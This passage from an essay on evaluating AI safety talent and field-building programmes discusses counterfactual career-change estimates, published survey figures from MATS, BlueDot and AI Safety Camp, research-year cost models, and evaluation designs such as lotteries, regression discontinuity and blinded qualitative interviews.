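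Stories can also change what programmes do. Asya Bergal's article also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader who runs online programmes concluded from its stories that personal encouragement matters a great deal, and wondered whether to add more of it to those programmes. That may be a good idea, but the reader was generalising from a handful of people chosen because things had gone well.

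The survey alone is not enough to support Bergal's recommendation that many new hires at research and policy organisations should do capacity-building instead. It is evidence that people's careers can be influenced, but it does not compare the value of influencing them with the value of doing research, and Bergal admits to having no rigorous method for making that comparison.

In *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement*, Claire Zabel described two concerns about the funder's decisions, that it might favour grants with impressive numbers and that it might engage in motivated reasoning. Zabel also regretted not having pushed harder for promising opportunities that were difficult to evaluate. The two concerns conflict, because a funder that gives numbers less weight can support more unusual projects but has fewer chances to discover that it was wrong.

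### Objections from readers

Readers of the LessWrong version of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argued mostly about what recruits would go on to do and hardly discussed the survey, but several of their objections concern things the survey did not measure.

One reader asked whether Bergal had considered what people give up when they move into AI. The reader had met dozens of people with experience in other worthwhile work, such as public health or helping the homeless, who seemed to feel pressure to make that move regardless of their skills. Another reader replied that the field needs many kinds of worker, and mentioned two doctors with public health backgrounds who now do exceptional work on AI risk. The 2020 survey did ask people to compare themselves with their peers, but a doctor who might have saved many lives in public health would give up more by moving than a typical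 classmate would.

Another reader expected that half of those who start studying AI safety in the next year would never catch up with AI systems' ability to do research. If so, a survey of people who entered the field between 2020 and 2022 would be a poor guide to the value of recruiting now. Someone answered that recruits are often useful within a year, and another reader thought that most of the benefit came from helping people understand the situation rather than from research. These replies may be correct, but neither follows from the survey, which measured what influenced people's careers, not what they achieved in them.

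Readers disagreed most sharply about harm. Some feared that programmes meant to improve safety also supply researchers to companies that are making AI more powerful. A defender cited MATS's figures that 49% of its alumni were working or interning on alignment or control and only 1.4% on capabilities, or about 3 in capabilities for every 100 in safety. In a later comment, someone who called MATS's graduates "our alumni" put the ratio at one to eight, or more than 12 for every 100. That still favours safety by a wide margin, provided the safety work does good.

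One reader suggested that the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic was, loosely speaking, a result of capacity-building, and that the whole effort had probably done net harm, counting them. Others answered that anyone who blames the movement for these companies should also credit it with making the danger widely known, and that without it the world would face the same risks with less preparation. Bergal's article acknowledges that such work can do harm by misrepresenting ideas, alienating potential allies or empowering the wrong people. It cites the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the fraudulent cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as an example of substantial harm. Bergal still judges the overall effect very positive.

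The surveys could not have settled this argument, because respondents reported how an organisation had helped them, not its effects on everyone else. In 2023, seven people named FTX's charitable foundation among their four most important influences. In 2020, OpenAI scored well enough for Rose to place it in the second tier of positive influences, but the critic on LessWrong would count its founding among the movement's most harmful results.

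## Counting career changes and comparing participants with non-participants

Coefficient Giving surveyed people who had done well and asked what had helped them. A training programme has a list of everyone it taught, so it can start with all of them and find out what they did afterwards. It still has to estimate how many of those who entered the field would have done so without the programme.

### From a budget to a cost per career change

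Suppose the charity that runs the ten-week AI safety course spends $200,000 a year and enrols 140 people, of whom 100 finish and 10 take jobs in the field. That comes to about $1,400 per enrolment, $2,000 per graduate and $20,000 per job.

The charity then asks the 10 whether they would have such a job if they had never taken the course. The share who say no is the counterfactual share, and

cost per career change = budget ÷ (new jobs × counterfactual share)

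| Counterfactual share | Career changes due to the course | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | $25,000 |
| 50% | 5 | $40,000 |
| 30% | 3 | $67,000 |
| 20% | 2 | $100,000 |

Every row describes the same course. An accountant can check its budget and anyone can look up the jobs, but the final cost can quadruple depending on what ten people guess they would have done without the course.

The table also assumes that every job would have stayed empty without the graduate. If employers would have filled half the jobs with someone equally good, each cost doubles, and the bottom row becomes $200,000.

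Many participants would have entered the field anyway, but later. Eight people who each start a year early add eight years of work to the field, while two people who would never have joined otherwise and who each stay for ten years add twenty. A programme that reports these as ten "career changes" hides that difference.

### What programmes have published

The clearest real example of this problem comes from a course that BlueDot Impact ran in 2022. The organisation's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports 450 applications, 342 offers and a cost of roughly £440 per student. Staff judged from the application forms that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. Two years later they searched for all 342 online and sent out a survey, and concluded that 123 were working on it more or less full time.

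That is a rise of 105, but 85 of them had written on their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety. BlueDot claims only to have helped these 85 enter the field sooner and do better work. The other 20 had shown no interest in such a career, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course. If each of the 342 places cost £440, the course cost about £1,400 for each of the 105 and £7,500 for each of the 20.

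BlueDot was right to separate the two groups and to compare what alumni said in 2024 with the plans they wrote before the course. But its own staff made the judgments, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022, in the middle of the period. Some people who had no interest in AI safety in January 2022 would have become interested by 2024 even without the course. BlueDot could have looked online for what the 108 applicants who got no offer did over the same two years, as it did for alumni, but its analysis doesn't mention them.

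MATS relies more on asking its alumni. In 2024 it surveyed people from its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. MATS reported that 78% of respondents were working on alignment, either in a job or independently. The share among all alumni of those programmes could be anywhere from 36%, if no non-respondents were doing such work, to 90%, if all of them were. The true share is probably well inside that range, but the survey doesn't provide enough information to narrow it further.

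Among those who had published research, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This figure is hard to use because it combines the two words, and "possibly" could mean a 10% chance.

A newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, has 123 respondents. MATS doesn't give a response rate, but 123 would be 28% of the 446 fellows it says it has trained over four years. The analysis covers the 106 respondents MATS could match to application data, and some cohorts contain as few as four people. About 83% of respondents from one 2024 cohort had published something since the fellowship, compared with 33% from the latest cohort, which had little time to publish.

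The employment results are confusing. In the table, between 83% and 100% of each cohort work at an AI safety organisation, but the commentary beside it gives a figure of 50–80% or more. According to the commentary, connections also mattered more to alumni than skills, although "increased research/technical skill" was the most common answer. MATS treats the survey as an upper bound on its impact because successful alumni were more likely to respond. It did not include this caveat when it told prospective applicants for its summer 2026 programme that about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security.

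Programs can avoid low response rates. Generation, a charity that trains people for jobs in 17 countries, gets answers from at least 93% of the graduates it contacts in the first year, 73% after one to two years, and roughly 55% after two to five. It spends less than 1% of its cost per learner on this. It has noticed that graduates without work are somewhat less likely to reply, which is a good reason to distrust a high success rate when only a minority of participants answer.

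Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, checked the published evidence from 17 talent programmes. Her audit, *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters 2026), found that only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims and only one gave a full cost per outcome. None had set its measures of success before a cohort began. MATS and ARENA, a technical training programme, published reports with relatively modest figures and some discussion of limitations. LASR Labs' claim that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security appeared only in recruitment posts, and the Talos Fellowship's figure of 70% appeared only in an appeal for donations. BlueDot more recently claimed that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but did not define an impactful role or give the number of graduates behind the figure.

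Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed internal investigations of MATS and never shared them. If so, the funder's decisions could rest on much better evidence than these reports. Outsiders cannot tell whether those investigations included people whom MATS turned down.

### Scoring how much a career change is worth

Career changes also differ in value, and 80,000 Hours has spent more than a decade looking for a unit that takes this into account. In *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014), it tried to value 107 significant changes of plan. Of the people who made them, 39 were "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate. They expected to donate more than £2.5 million over the next three years and credited 80,000 Hours with £700,000 of that. They had donated £200,000 when the estimate was made. Most of the estimated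 value therefore depended on people correctly predicting how much they would donate and correctly judging how much of that was due to 80,000 Hours.

For routine monitoring, 80,000 Hours counted significant plan changes. Its *New definition of a significant plan change* required someone to tell the charity that it had caused them to change their intended career in a way they thought would increase their lifetime impact. The count therefore relied on people's own judgement of the cause and the improvement, and it measured changes in intentions rather than jobs. The charity planned to address these problems in a separate evaluation every year or two. *Update on number of significant plan changes* reported a total of 453 by the end of 2015.

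80,000 Hours thought some changes were more than 100 times as valuable as others. Small changes were also the most common, so a raw count could rise while the charity was achieving less. It therefore began to score the changes, and called the resulting measure "impact-adjusted significant plan changes". A typical change with a score of 1 was a pledge to donate part of one's income, and the charity considered a change with a score of 10 as valuable as ten of those.

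In 2019 it replaced these scores with two other units. The first, the discounted, impact-adjusted peak year (DIPY), was an attempt to measure how much valuable work a change would lead to over a career. Staff estimated it from detailed case studies. The work took hundreds of hours and lagged years behind events. Different staff members often disagreed about the same case, and the same person could give a different answer on another occasion. Staff also interviewed many of the people whose career changes they were assessing, and those people may have wanted to please the staff. Staff couldn't publish the case studies.

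The second unit, the criteria-based plan change, was much simpler. It counted anyone who had taken a different job or degree, if there was at least a 30% chance that they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours. In a 2022 survey of its users, 1,021 people said that the charity had increased their impact, and 266 of them met this standard. If all 266 had been exactly at the 30% threshold, 80,000 Hours would have caused about 80 of the changes. The charity has since stopped looking for one number to maximise and now weighs several imperfect sources of evidence.

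### An outside assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Arb Research. In *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin tried to estimate how many researchers the camp had added to the field. Only 24 people, about 10% of all participants, answered their survey, so they also looked up the publications of 101 people from three earlier camps.

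The estimate depended a great deal on the method:

| Method | Share converted to AI safety research |
|---|---|
| First publication on AI or AI safety came after the camp | 21 of 101 (21%) |
| The same, leaving out people with earlier research experience in related fields | 8 of 101 (8%) |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| The same, assuming it was pivotal for nobody who didn't reply | 4 of 249 (1.6%) |

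Holton settled on 5–10%. With about 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, this gave a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher. At 1.6%, the range would have been about $37,000 to $187,000.

Holton had expected almost everyone to be heading into the field already and was surprised to find clear exceptions, which makes the favourable result somewhat more convincing. But both of Arb's directors were alumni of the camp and commented on the draft, and the report names one of them, Gavin Leech, as a typical researcher the camp had produced. Holton and Yagudin disclose this. They assume that more AI safety research is good and that the camp harmed nobody, and they did not try to measure the research's quality.

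Thomas-Walters singled out the camp for commissioning an outside study and publishing even its least flattering estimate. Kidd thought the camp did this largely because it was having trouble raising money. Both could be right, and if so, a programme with secure funding may have little reason to invite such scrutiny.

### Research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building organisation, published models that use a single unit, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), to compare programmes as different as a student group and a conference workshop. One QARY is a year of full-time work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, at their peak productivity. The definition also assumes that the scientist does the work now, stays in the profession, and studies something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness,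 the problem of making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them. A year of work by someone who differs from this standard counts as more or less than one QARY.

benefit = expected QARYs with the programme − expected QARYs without it

cost-effectiveness = benefit ÷ cost in millions of dollars

In an invented example, a student's work is worth half as much as a research scientist's, and the topic is twice as relevant as adversarial robustness. The student will start in three years and has a 50% chance of still being in the profession. The Center treats research as losing 20% of its value with each year of delay, so a three-year delay leaves 0.8³, or 51%, of the value. The student's first year of work is worth 0.5 × 2 × 0.51 × 0.5, or about a quarter of a QARY. The modeller still has to subtract what the student would have produced without the programme.

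| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, a fellowship for teenagers | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a research prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at the NeurIPS conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at the same conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

According to the model, the social event produced a year of research for about $35 and was some 6,000 times as cost-effective as Atlas. These figures shouldn't be taken literally, and the Center warns against quoting its numbers out of context. The ranking depends mostly on spending per participant and participants' seniority. The modellers assumed that the programs had fairly similar effects on the relevance of each participant's research, so the result is not evidence that social events work.

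The Center also modelled an imaginary prize like the Trojan Detection Challenge, with $15,000 less in awards and a topic it considered more relevant. The benefit rose from 26 QARYs to 490, so a funder who disagreed about the topic would get a very different answer. The discount rate also affects the results. With the 20% rate, one year of research today is worth six years of research done eight years from now. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year would consider it worth less than a quarter of a year of that later research. Since students start research later than professionals, the choice of rate can change which group's programmes look better.

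The model is useful because people can see where they disagree. When a reader asked how AI Safety Camp compared, the camp's assessor at Arb Research assumed that each new researcher would cost $30,000 and provide ten QARYs after discounting, or 333 QARYs per $1 million. But at a discount rate of 20% a year, even an endless career at the standard level adds up to only five QARYs. Ten makes sense only if the camp's recruits are at least twice as good as the standard researcher, they work on much more relevant topics, or the discount rate is lower.

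### Minutes of attention

Outreach reaches people whose careers nobody can follow. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to compare AI safety channels on YouTube anyway, in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025). Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment

They gave a randomly chosen person an audience quality of 1. Influential, wealthy or talented viewers count for more, up to perhaps a billion for an audience of only the US president. Fidelity measures how well a video conveys its message and how important that message is, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants viewers to hear.

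Suppose 100,000 people watch a third of a ten-minute video, for a total of about 330,000 minutes. If the audience scores 4 and the other two factors are 0.5 each, the three multiply to 1 and the total stays the same. If the video cost $2,000, that is about 165 adjusted minutes per dollar. Raising the audience score to 12 would triple the result.

That was roughly the difference between Miles, whose audience scored 12, and the animated channel Rational Animations, whose audience scored 4. Abramovitch had asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and all of them mentioned Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. But a survey of people around the field will favour the channel that was there when they joined and miss viewers who watched and did nothing, so it again selects on the outcome.

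Good channels produced 150 to 300 adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar. For comparison, Abramovitch and Chen estimated that a dollar would buy about 10 unadjusted minutes if spent paying people the average global wage to watch, and about 8 if spent on YouTube advertising.

Even the basic data were unreliable. One creator replied that his short videos had earned 389 adjusted minutes per dollar, not the 18 in the table, because the estimate had understated his viewing figures by a factor of ten and overstated his costs. Abramovitch answered that the costs should include the creator's unpaid time, and put them at $26,000 rather than the creator's $8,000. With the creator's viewing figures and Abramovitch's costs, the result would be about 120 adjusted minutes per dollar. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* makes a more basic objection, that minutes are the wrong thing to count if the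 aim is for viewers to take action.

### Finding out what would have happened

All of these units depend on an estimate of what people would have done without the programme, and so far that estimate has been a guess. An evaluator can instead observe similar people who didn't take part.

The most reliable way to estimate the course's effect is to allocate places at random. If 280 good applicants want 140 places, the charity can hold a lottery and look up everyone's job 18 months later. Suppose 35% of the winners and 20% of the losers have entered the field by then. The course then raised the rate by 15 percentage points, and about 43% of the winners who entered did so because of it. The charity can use that figure instead of guessing the counterfactual share. The same comparison could also have shown that the course had no effect.

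In a staggered roll-out, every applicant gets a place, but some start later. If half start in spring and half in autumn, what the autumn group does over the summer shows what the spring group would have done without the programme. This is easier to accept than a lottery, but the comparison ends when the autumn group starts, and people who know they have an autumn place may put off looking for a job.

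Programmes that score their applicants can also compare those just above and just below the admission cut-off. Evaluators call this a regression discontinuity design. In an invented example, the charity admits everyone who scores 70 or more:

| Score | Admitted? | Entered the field |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59 | No | 10% |
| 60–69 | No | 20% |
| 70–79 | Yes | 40% |
| 80–89 | Yes | 50% |

If the groups are the same size, 45% of admitted applicants and 15% of rejected ones entered the field, a difference of 30 points. But people with higher scores were already more likely to enter, by about 10 points per band. If that trend continued, 30% of the 70–79 group would have entered without the course, so the course added only 10 points.

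This works best if selectors can't tell applicants near the cut-off apart, which seems to be true of AI safety fellowships. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers, in which the two who later did best were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test helped predict who got in but had almost no relationship with those ratings. Mentors rated only admitted applicants, which makes any relationship look weaker than it is, but luck clearly plays a large part in who gets in near the cut-off.

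Rejection can itself affect what applicants do next. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied Dutch researchers who had narrowly won or missed an early-career grant. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much funding as the others, partly because the others applied for funding less often. If a fellowship's rejections discourage people from working on AI safety, comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed out will overstate the fellowship's benefit.

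### Economics lessons for judges

One of the best studies of a programme like this concerns American judges. From 1976 to 1999, an institute founded by Henry Manne, a legal scholar and leading figure in the law and economics movement, taught economics to federal judges in intensive two-week courses. Businesses and conservative foundations funded the courses, and almost half of all federal judges attended. The movement held that judges should pay more attention to incentives and efficiency. The programme was a fairly pure form of field-building, because it taught people who already held powerful jobs and left them to decide how to use the ideas.

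In *Ideas Have Consequences* (2022), Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu measured what the judges did next. They matched the published opinions of the federal appeals courts, and about a million criminal sentences from the district courts, to the judges who had attended.

Ash and colleagues compared each appeals judge's decisions before and after the course. Judges who already liked free markets may have been keener to go, so simply comparing those who attended with those who didn't would have been misleading. To allow for changes affecting all judges, the study also tracked judges who had not attended, or had not attended yet. Suppose, for illustration, that the trained judges went from ruling against government regulators in 40% of cases to 50%, while the others went from 40% to 44%. The estimated effect would be 10 − 4, or 6 percentage points. The appeals courts also generally assign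 cases to judges at random, so trained judges could not have produced the difference by choosing cases that suited them.

After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions. They voted more conservatively in economic cases and ruled against regulatory agencies more often. Trained district court judges also imposed harsher criminal sentences, and the gap became clearer after the Supreme Court gave judges more freedom over sentencing in 2005.

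Judges chose when to attend, so some might have gone just as their views were starting to change. Ash and colleagues tried to account for this by adjusting for many characteristics that predicted when judges attended, and the results held up. This evidence is weaker than if attendance dates had been assigned by lottery, but much stronger than asking judges whether the course had influenced them. Many would probably have denied it, since judges are not supposed to let a two-week course change their ideology.

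The institute could not control the study's findings, because they came from court records, which cover every ruling whether or not a judge fills in a survey. Those records might have shown no change. The study can't establish whether the rulings were better, and the same results could look like a success to the institute's backers and proof of harm to a trade union.

Parts of this would be hard for AI safety programmes to copy, because a student has no earlier research career to compare with the later one, whereas a judge does the same kind of work for years before and after a course. But programmes can look up jobs and publications for people they rejected, much as Ash and colleagues looked up rulings by judges who never attended.

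### How many people a comparison needs

A small study can easily miss a real effect. The usual standard is to accept a 5% risk of finding an effect that isn't there and to want an 80% chance of detecting one that is. For a comparison of two proportions, p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The two numbers in the first bracket correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Detecting a rise from 20% to 35% in the share of people entering the field requires n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0225, or about 135 people in each group. More exact formulas give slightly larger numbers, so a careful evaluator would plan for about 140 in each group. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,100 in each.

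Most fellowships are smaller than this. ARENA takes about 30 people at a time and LASR Labs 12 to 16. For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS received about 2,200 applications, made about 120 offers and put 63 more people on a waiting list. Comparing those two groups would reliably detect only an effect of around 20 percentage points or more. A regression discontinuity design needs considerably more people than a lottery because it relies mainly on applicants near the cut-off. Thomas-Walters therefore suggests combining data from several programmes, though the result would be an average across them.

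If a study with 30 people in each group finds no clear difference, it shows very little about whether the programme worked. Evaluators should publish the range of effects that the data can't rule out, so that readers don't conclude that the programme failed.

### Nobody has looked at the rejected applicants

No AI safety programme appears to have published a follow-up of the applicants it rejected, or to have allocated places at random. Thomas-Walters found neither in the 17 programmes she audited, although all of them score their applicants and have their contact details. The nearest example she found in effective altruism was a 2024 survey by Fodor and Tidmarsh, who compared people who had attended the movement's EAGx conferences with people who had not, but did not use the conferences' admission decisions. ML4Good, which runs short AI safety training camps, responded to her audit by publishing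 its own impact assessment and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

In the comments on *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Kidd gave several reasons why MATS doesn't randomise. Its mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and the best would not accept people picked by lottery. The most valuable results, such as new organisations, take 6 to 18 months to appear. Kidd also expects very powerful AI within a few years, so a cohort of slightly weaker fellows seems a large sacrifice for information that would arrive late.

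These are serious objections to a lottery, but as Thomas-Walters pointed out, they don't apply to looking up people MATS has already rejected, since that wouldn't change any admissions decisions. Kidd also said that the main aim was to get talented people into the field quickly, not to recruit people who would never have come. Whether MATS does this can also be tested, by comparing how long accepted and rejected applicants took to find their first job in AI safety.

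A member of ML4Good's team raised a harder problem, which is that the three best participants in a typical cohort of 15 may achieve more than the other 12 combined. Selectors can't be sure who those three will be, but the commenter could not recall anyone from the lowest-rated tenth of those admitted being among the best. Comparing applicants around the cut-off would measure the effect on the fifteenth and sixteenth applicants and miss the people for whom the programme mainly exists. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. This is plausible, but Hobbhahn's account of MATS and Apollo Research suggests it is not always true. A comparison around the cut-off is more useful for deciding whether to add ten places than whether a programme should exist.

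A comparison with rejected applicants would also understate the total effect of training if they went to another fellowship. It would then measure how much better MATS is than that fellowship, which is useful to MATS but less useful to a funder that pays for both.

None of these designs would show whether an employer had another equally good candidate. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire a programme's graduate, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if the graduate hadn't applied. The answer matters more as programmes grow. She cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that research fellowships alone will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, in a field that seems to have a greater shortage of senior mentors and managers than of junior researchers.

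MATS already has most of what it would need for a first comparison of participants with non-participants. It has linked applications from five cohorts to mentors' ratings and alumni publications to improve its selection. About 600 people reached the final stage for summer 2026, and roughly 480 of them got no offer. MATS could follow up the equivalent group from earlier cohorts mostly by reading public profiles, but it would need the applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data.

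## Protecting an evaluation from its own assumptions

Following up rejected applicants would give a training programme a better sample. A funder's assumptions can also enter an evaluation through the questions, the judges and the standard of success, and each needs its own safeguard.

White and Phillips (2012) catalogued the errors that evaluators and their informants tend to make. Their paper covers evaluations with too few cases for a statistical comparison, such as an evaluation of a campaign to change one national policy. Both worked at the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which funds studies of development programmes. Its outside reviewers largely agreed on what makes a good statistical study. But in *Can we do small n impact evaluations?*, White doubted that ten evaluators in a room could agree on the best design for a study with too few cases for statistics.

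### How people misjudge causes

People often tell interviewers what they think the interviewers want to hear, which White and Phillips call courtesy bias. In Madagascar, patients leaving a clinic were interviewed by someone they associated with it, and they reported more satisfaction with their treatment than people in household surveys of the same areas. The two groups gave similar answers about factual matters such as supplies. In Ghana, new cooking stoves did not reduce people's exposure to harmful fumes, but users still reported better health. Their training had emphasised the health benefits, so they may have been polite, or may have felt better because they expected to. A fellowship that surveys its own alumni faces much the same risk of courtesy bias as the clinic, because alumni associate the survey with the programme they are assessing.

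People are also quicker to credit individuals than circumstances, a bias psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. A graduate of the ten-week AI safety course may remember an inspiring instructor and forget that ChatGPT had just come out and employers had started hiring.

An exception is that people tend to credit themselves for success and blame circumstances or other people for failure. White and Phillips accuse the World Bank of this self-serving bias in its judgments of "structural adjustment" loans, which it made to governments that agreed to reform their economies. The Bank credited the programme when a country's economy improved, but when it didn't, the Bank usually said the government had failed to carry out the reforms properly. If the Bank always reasoned like this, no economic result could count against its advice.

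The Bank's excuse may sometimes have been true. An evaluator could test this by recording how fully each government had carried out the reforms before looking at how its economy had done. The charity with the ten-week course could likewise record whether each session went to plan before it looked up participants' jobs.

White and Phillips also criticise the Bank for dating reform from its first loan, although some governments had already been reforming for years. A fellowship makes the same mistake if it dates a fellow's interest in AI safety from the day the fellowship began.

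These errors can help a weak programme meet most of Mayne's conditions for a credible contribution, because its participants will say that it caused the change. White and Phillips conclude that largely qualitative studies will tend to overstate a programme's effect unless evaluators deal with such biases explicitly. They seem to be right about the direction of the error in most cases, but they don't estimate its size. Some people also give a programme too little credit, as Hive found when it checked its members' claims.

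### Hearing from people unlike the evaluator

Evaluators may go easy on a client who could hire them again. White and Phillips suspect that friendship biases evaluators even more, because it is hard to write a critical report about people they have come to like.

Evaluators also give too much weight to the people they happen to meet. In one experiment, participants watched a video of a conversation that showed only one of the two speakers, and most thought that speaker had played the more important part. Evaluators of development projects mostly meet programme staff, other agencies' staff and selected officials. They seldom talk to members of parliament, village chiefs, trade unions or journalists, who might explain the same events quite differently.

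White and Phillips therefore want evaluators to list everyone with a stake in the programme before deciding whom to interview. For the ten-week course, the list would include people who dropped out, applicants it rejected, employers who turned its graduates down, and machine-learning researchers who dislike the field. The evaluator could then pick names at random from each group. If the charity suggests the names instead, even a very long list of interviewees may include no critics.

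They also recommend recording interviews, having several people take notes and compare them, and collecting the same information in every case. Like process tracers, they want evaluators to work out what evidence to expect if each rival explanation were true.

*Bias and debiasing strategies in qualitative data collection* describes a widespread view that little can reduce bias in qualitative research. White and Phillips are more hopeful. Their remedies are sensible, but they argue for them without comparing evaluations that used them with evaluations that didn't. Two note-takers may also make the same mistake if both admire the programme.

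### Interviews that don't name the programme

White and Phillips see little value in asking participants directly what a programme caused. An interviewer can instead ask what has changed in their lives and why, without mentioning the programme. Copestake, Morsink and Remnant (2019), in *Attributing Development Impact*, describe a method built around this idea, the Qualitative Impact Protocol, or QuIP. It has five main steps:

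1. The evaluator chooses a sample from the people the programme meant to help. A standard study has 24 interviews and four focus groups, which two researchers can complete in about a week.
2. Independent researchers conduct the interviews. Where possible, they don't know which project the study concerns or who is paying for it, as BetterEvaluation's *Qualitative impact assessment protocol* explains. They therefore can't reveal it to the people they interview.
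3. They ask about changes in people's lives over a recent period and the reasons for them.
4. An analyst who did none of the interviews classifies each claim about a cause.
5. The evaluator tells the commissioning organisation and others what the interviews contained, and they discuss what it means.

Copestake and colleagues call this "blindfolding" because, unlike blinding, people can undo it at any time.

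The analyst marks a claim as explicit if the person names the programme, implicit if the claim fits the programme's theory of change without naming it, and incidental if it concerns something else. In an invented study of the ten-week course, an interviewer asks former students how their working lives have changed since 2024:

| What the former student says | How the analyst classifies it |
|---|---|
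| The course persuaded me to leave my job at a bank. | Explicit, positive |
| A researcher I met told me about a vacancy. | Implicit, positive |
| My employer started using AI for everything, and I began to worry about it. | Incidental |
| The course made the problem seem hopeless, so I dropped the idea. | Explicit, negative |

This could produce an unfavourable result, because all 24 people might explain their careers without mentioning the course. Some may have forgotten it, but if it had transformed their lives, several would probably mention it.

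The second row is a weak point because the analyst has to know the programme's theory to classify claims, and could be too generous with implicit ones. For example, the former student may have met the researcher at a party. But readers with access to the transcripts can trace each count in the results back to what somebody said, and disagree with the classification.

The method's developers piloted it in Ethiopia and Malawi. *Managing relationships in qualitative impact evaluation*, by Goshu, Mvula and colleagues, reports that the team kept interviewers and respondents unaware of the project, then told them about it in stages as a further check on the findings. Copestake and colleagues also include a study of volunteer medical educators in Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi, which is close to field-building. Some of the Malawian medical students' claims were classed as explicit and negative, so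 the method can pick up complaints about the programme.

BetterEvaluation does not consider QuIP useful for judging how large a change was. Hiding the programme's name does not correct for faulty memory or the tendency to credit people rather than circumstances. The method's advocates also have a stake in it, since Remnant led the creation of Bath Social and Development Research, which sells QuIP studies.

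Blindfolding would be hard in AI safety. A farmer in Malawi may deal with several charities and not know which one is behind an interview, but an AI safety researcher asked what influenced their career will probably guess that Coefficient Giving or one of its grantees is involved. An interviewer who knows the field well may guess too, and one who doesn't may misunderstand the answers.

A partial version still seems possible. A university's careers researchers could interview a mix of the course's former students, rejected applicants and other computer science graduates about how their plans had changed. Neither the interviewers nor the respondents would need to know that the study concerned AI safety. The researchers would have to tell respondents at the start that they would not name the funder until later, and let them withdraw their answers once they knew who it was.

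Blind review would be simpler. A programme could give reviewers papers by its fellows and by applicants it had narrowly rejected, with the names removed. The reviewers would recognise a few, but they could rate most of them without knowing which ones were supposed to be better.

### Independence and access

An evaluator hired by the funder can read its files and interview its grantees, but depends on the funder for the fee and perhaps for the next contract. An outsider is freer to criticise but may be limited to information they can find online.

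Funders have little reason to pay for severe criticism. Copestake and colleagues point out that when indicators are already improving, investors who want to do good gain little from finding out how much of the improvement they caused. They also note that aid professionals may bury negative findings that could weaken political support for aid. Funders of AI safety training are in a similar position, because headcounts were rising anyway.

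A funder can make a hired evaluator more independent by agreeing to publish the report whatever it concludes and by letting the evaluator choose which grants to examine. It could also have another organisation select the evaluator. Hiring more evaluators from the same social circle would help much less because, like similar experts on a panel, they would probably share the same assumptions.

### Outside reviews of AI safety funders

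Outsiders have reviewed some AI safety funders and their grants, mostly on a small scale. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked up what had happened to grants from two rounds of the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund made small and often speculative grants, many of them for AI safety, and at least two years had passed since each one. Sempere searched Google and two online forums, and judged 23 grants worth $803,650:

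| Sempere's judgment | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere's sample is much better than a list of success stories because it includes every grant in the two rounds except five, which Sempere left out over possible conflicts of interest. Eleven of the 23 grants evaluated, with about 40% of the money, did at least as well as expected. If all six grants with unclear results had also succeeded, the total would have been 17.

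Working without access can lead an evaluator to misjudge unclear grants. Sempere at first took a lack of public information as a sign of failure, but then followed up on some of the grants and found that a few had produced unpublished or hard-to-find work. In another case, Sempere relied partly on the grantee's own account. A community centre in Moscow reported that a $50,000 grant had kept it going until it could support itself, and Sempere judged the grant to be as successful as expected.

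"Expected" is also a flexible standard, since Sempere had to work out afterwards what each grant should have achieved. Robert Miles received $39,000 for videos about AI safety, and his average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated this "more successful than expected" but said it was still uncertain whether the videos produced researchers or donors, or changed society more widely.

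Sempere kept the full set of judgments private to protect grantees who had taken reasonable risks, but shared it with some of the fund's managers. Several of them found it at least somewhat useful. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done something similar.

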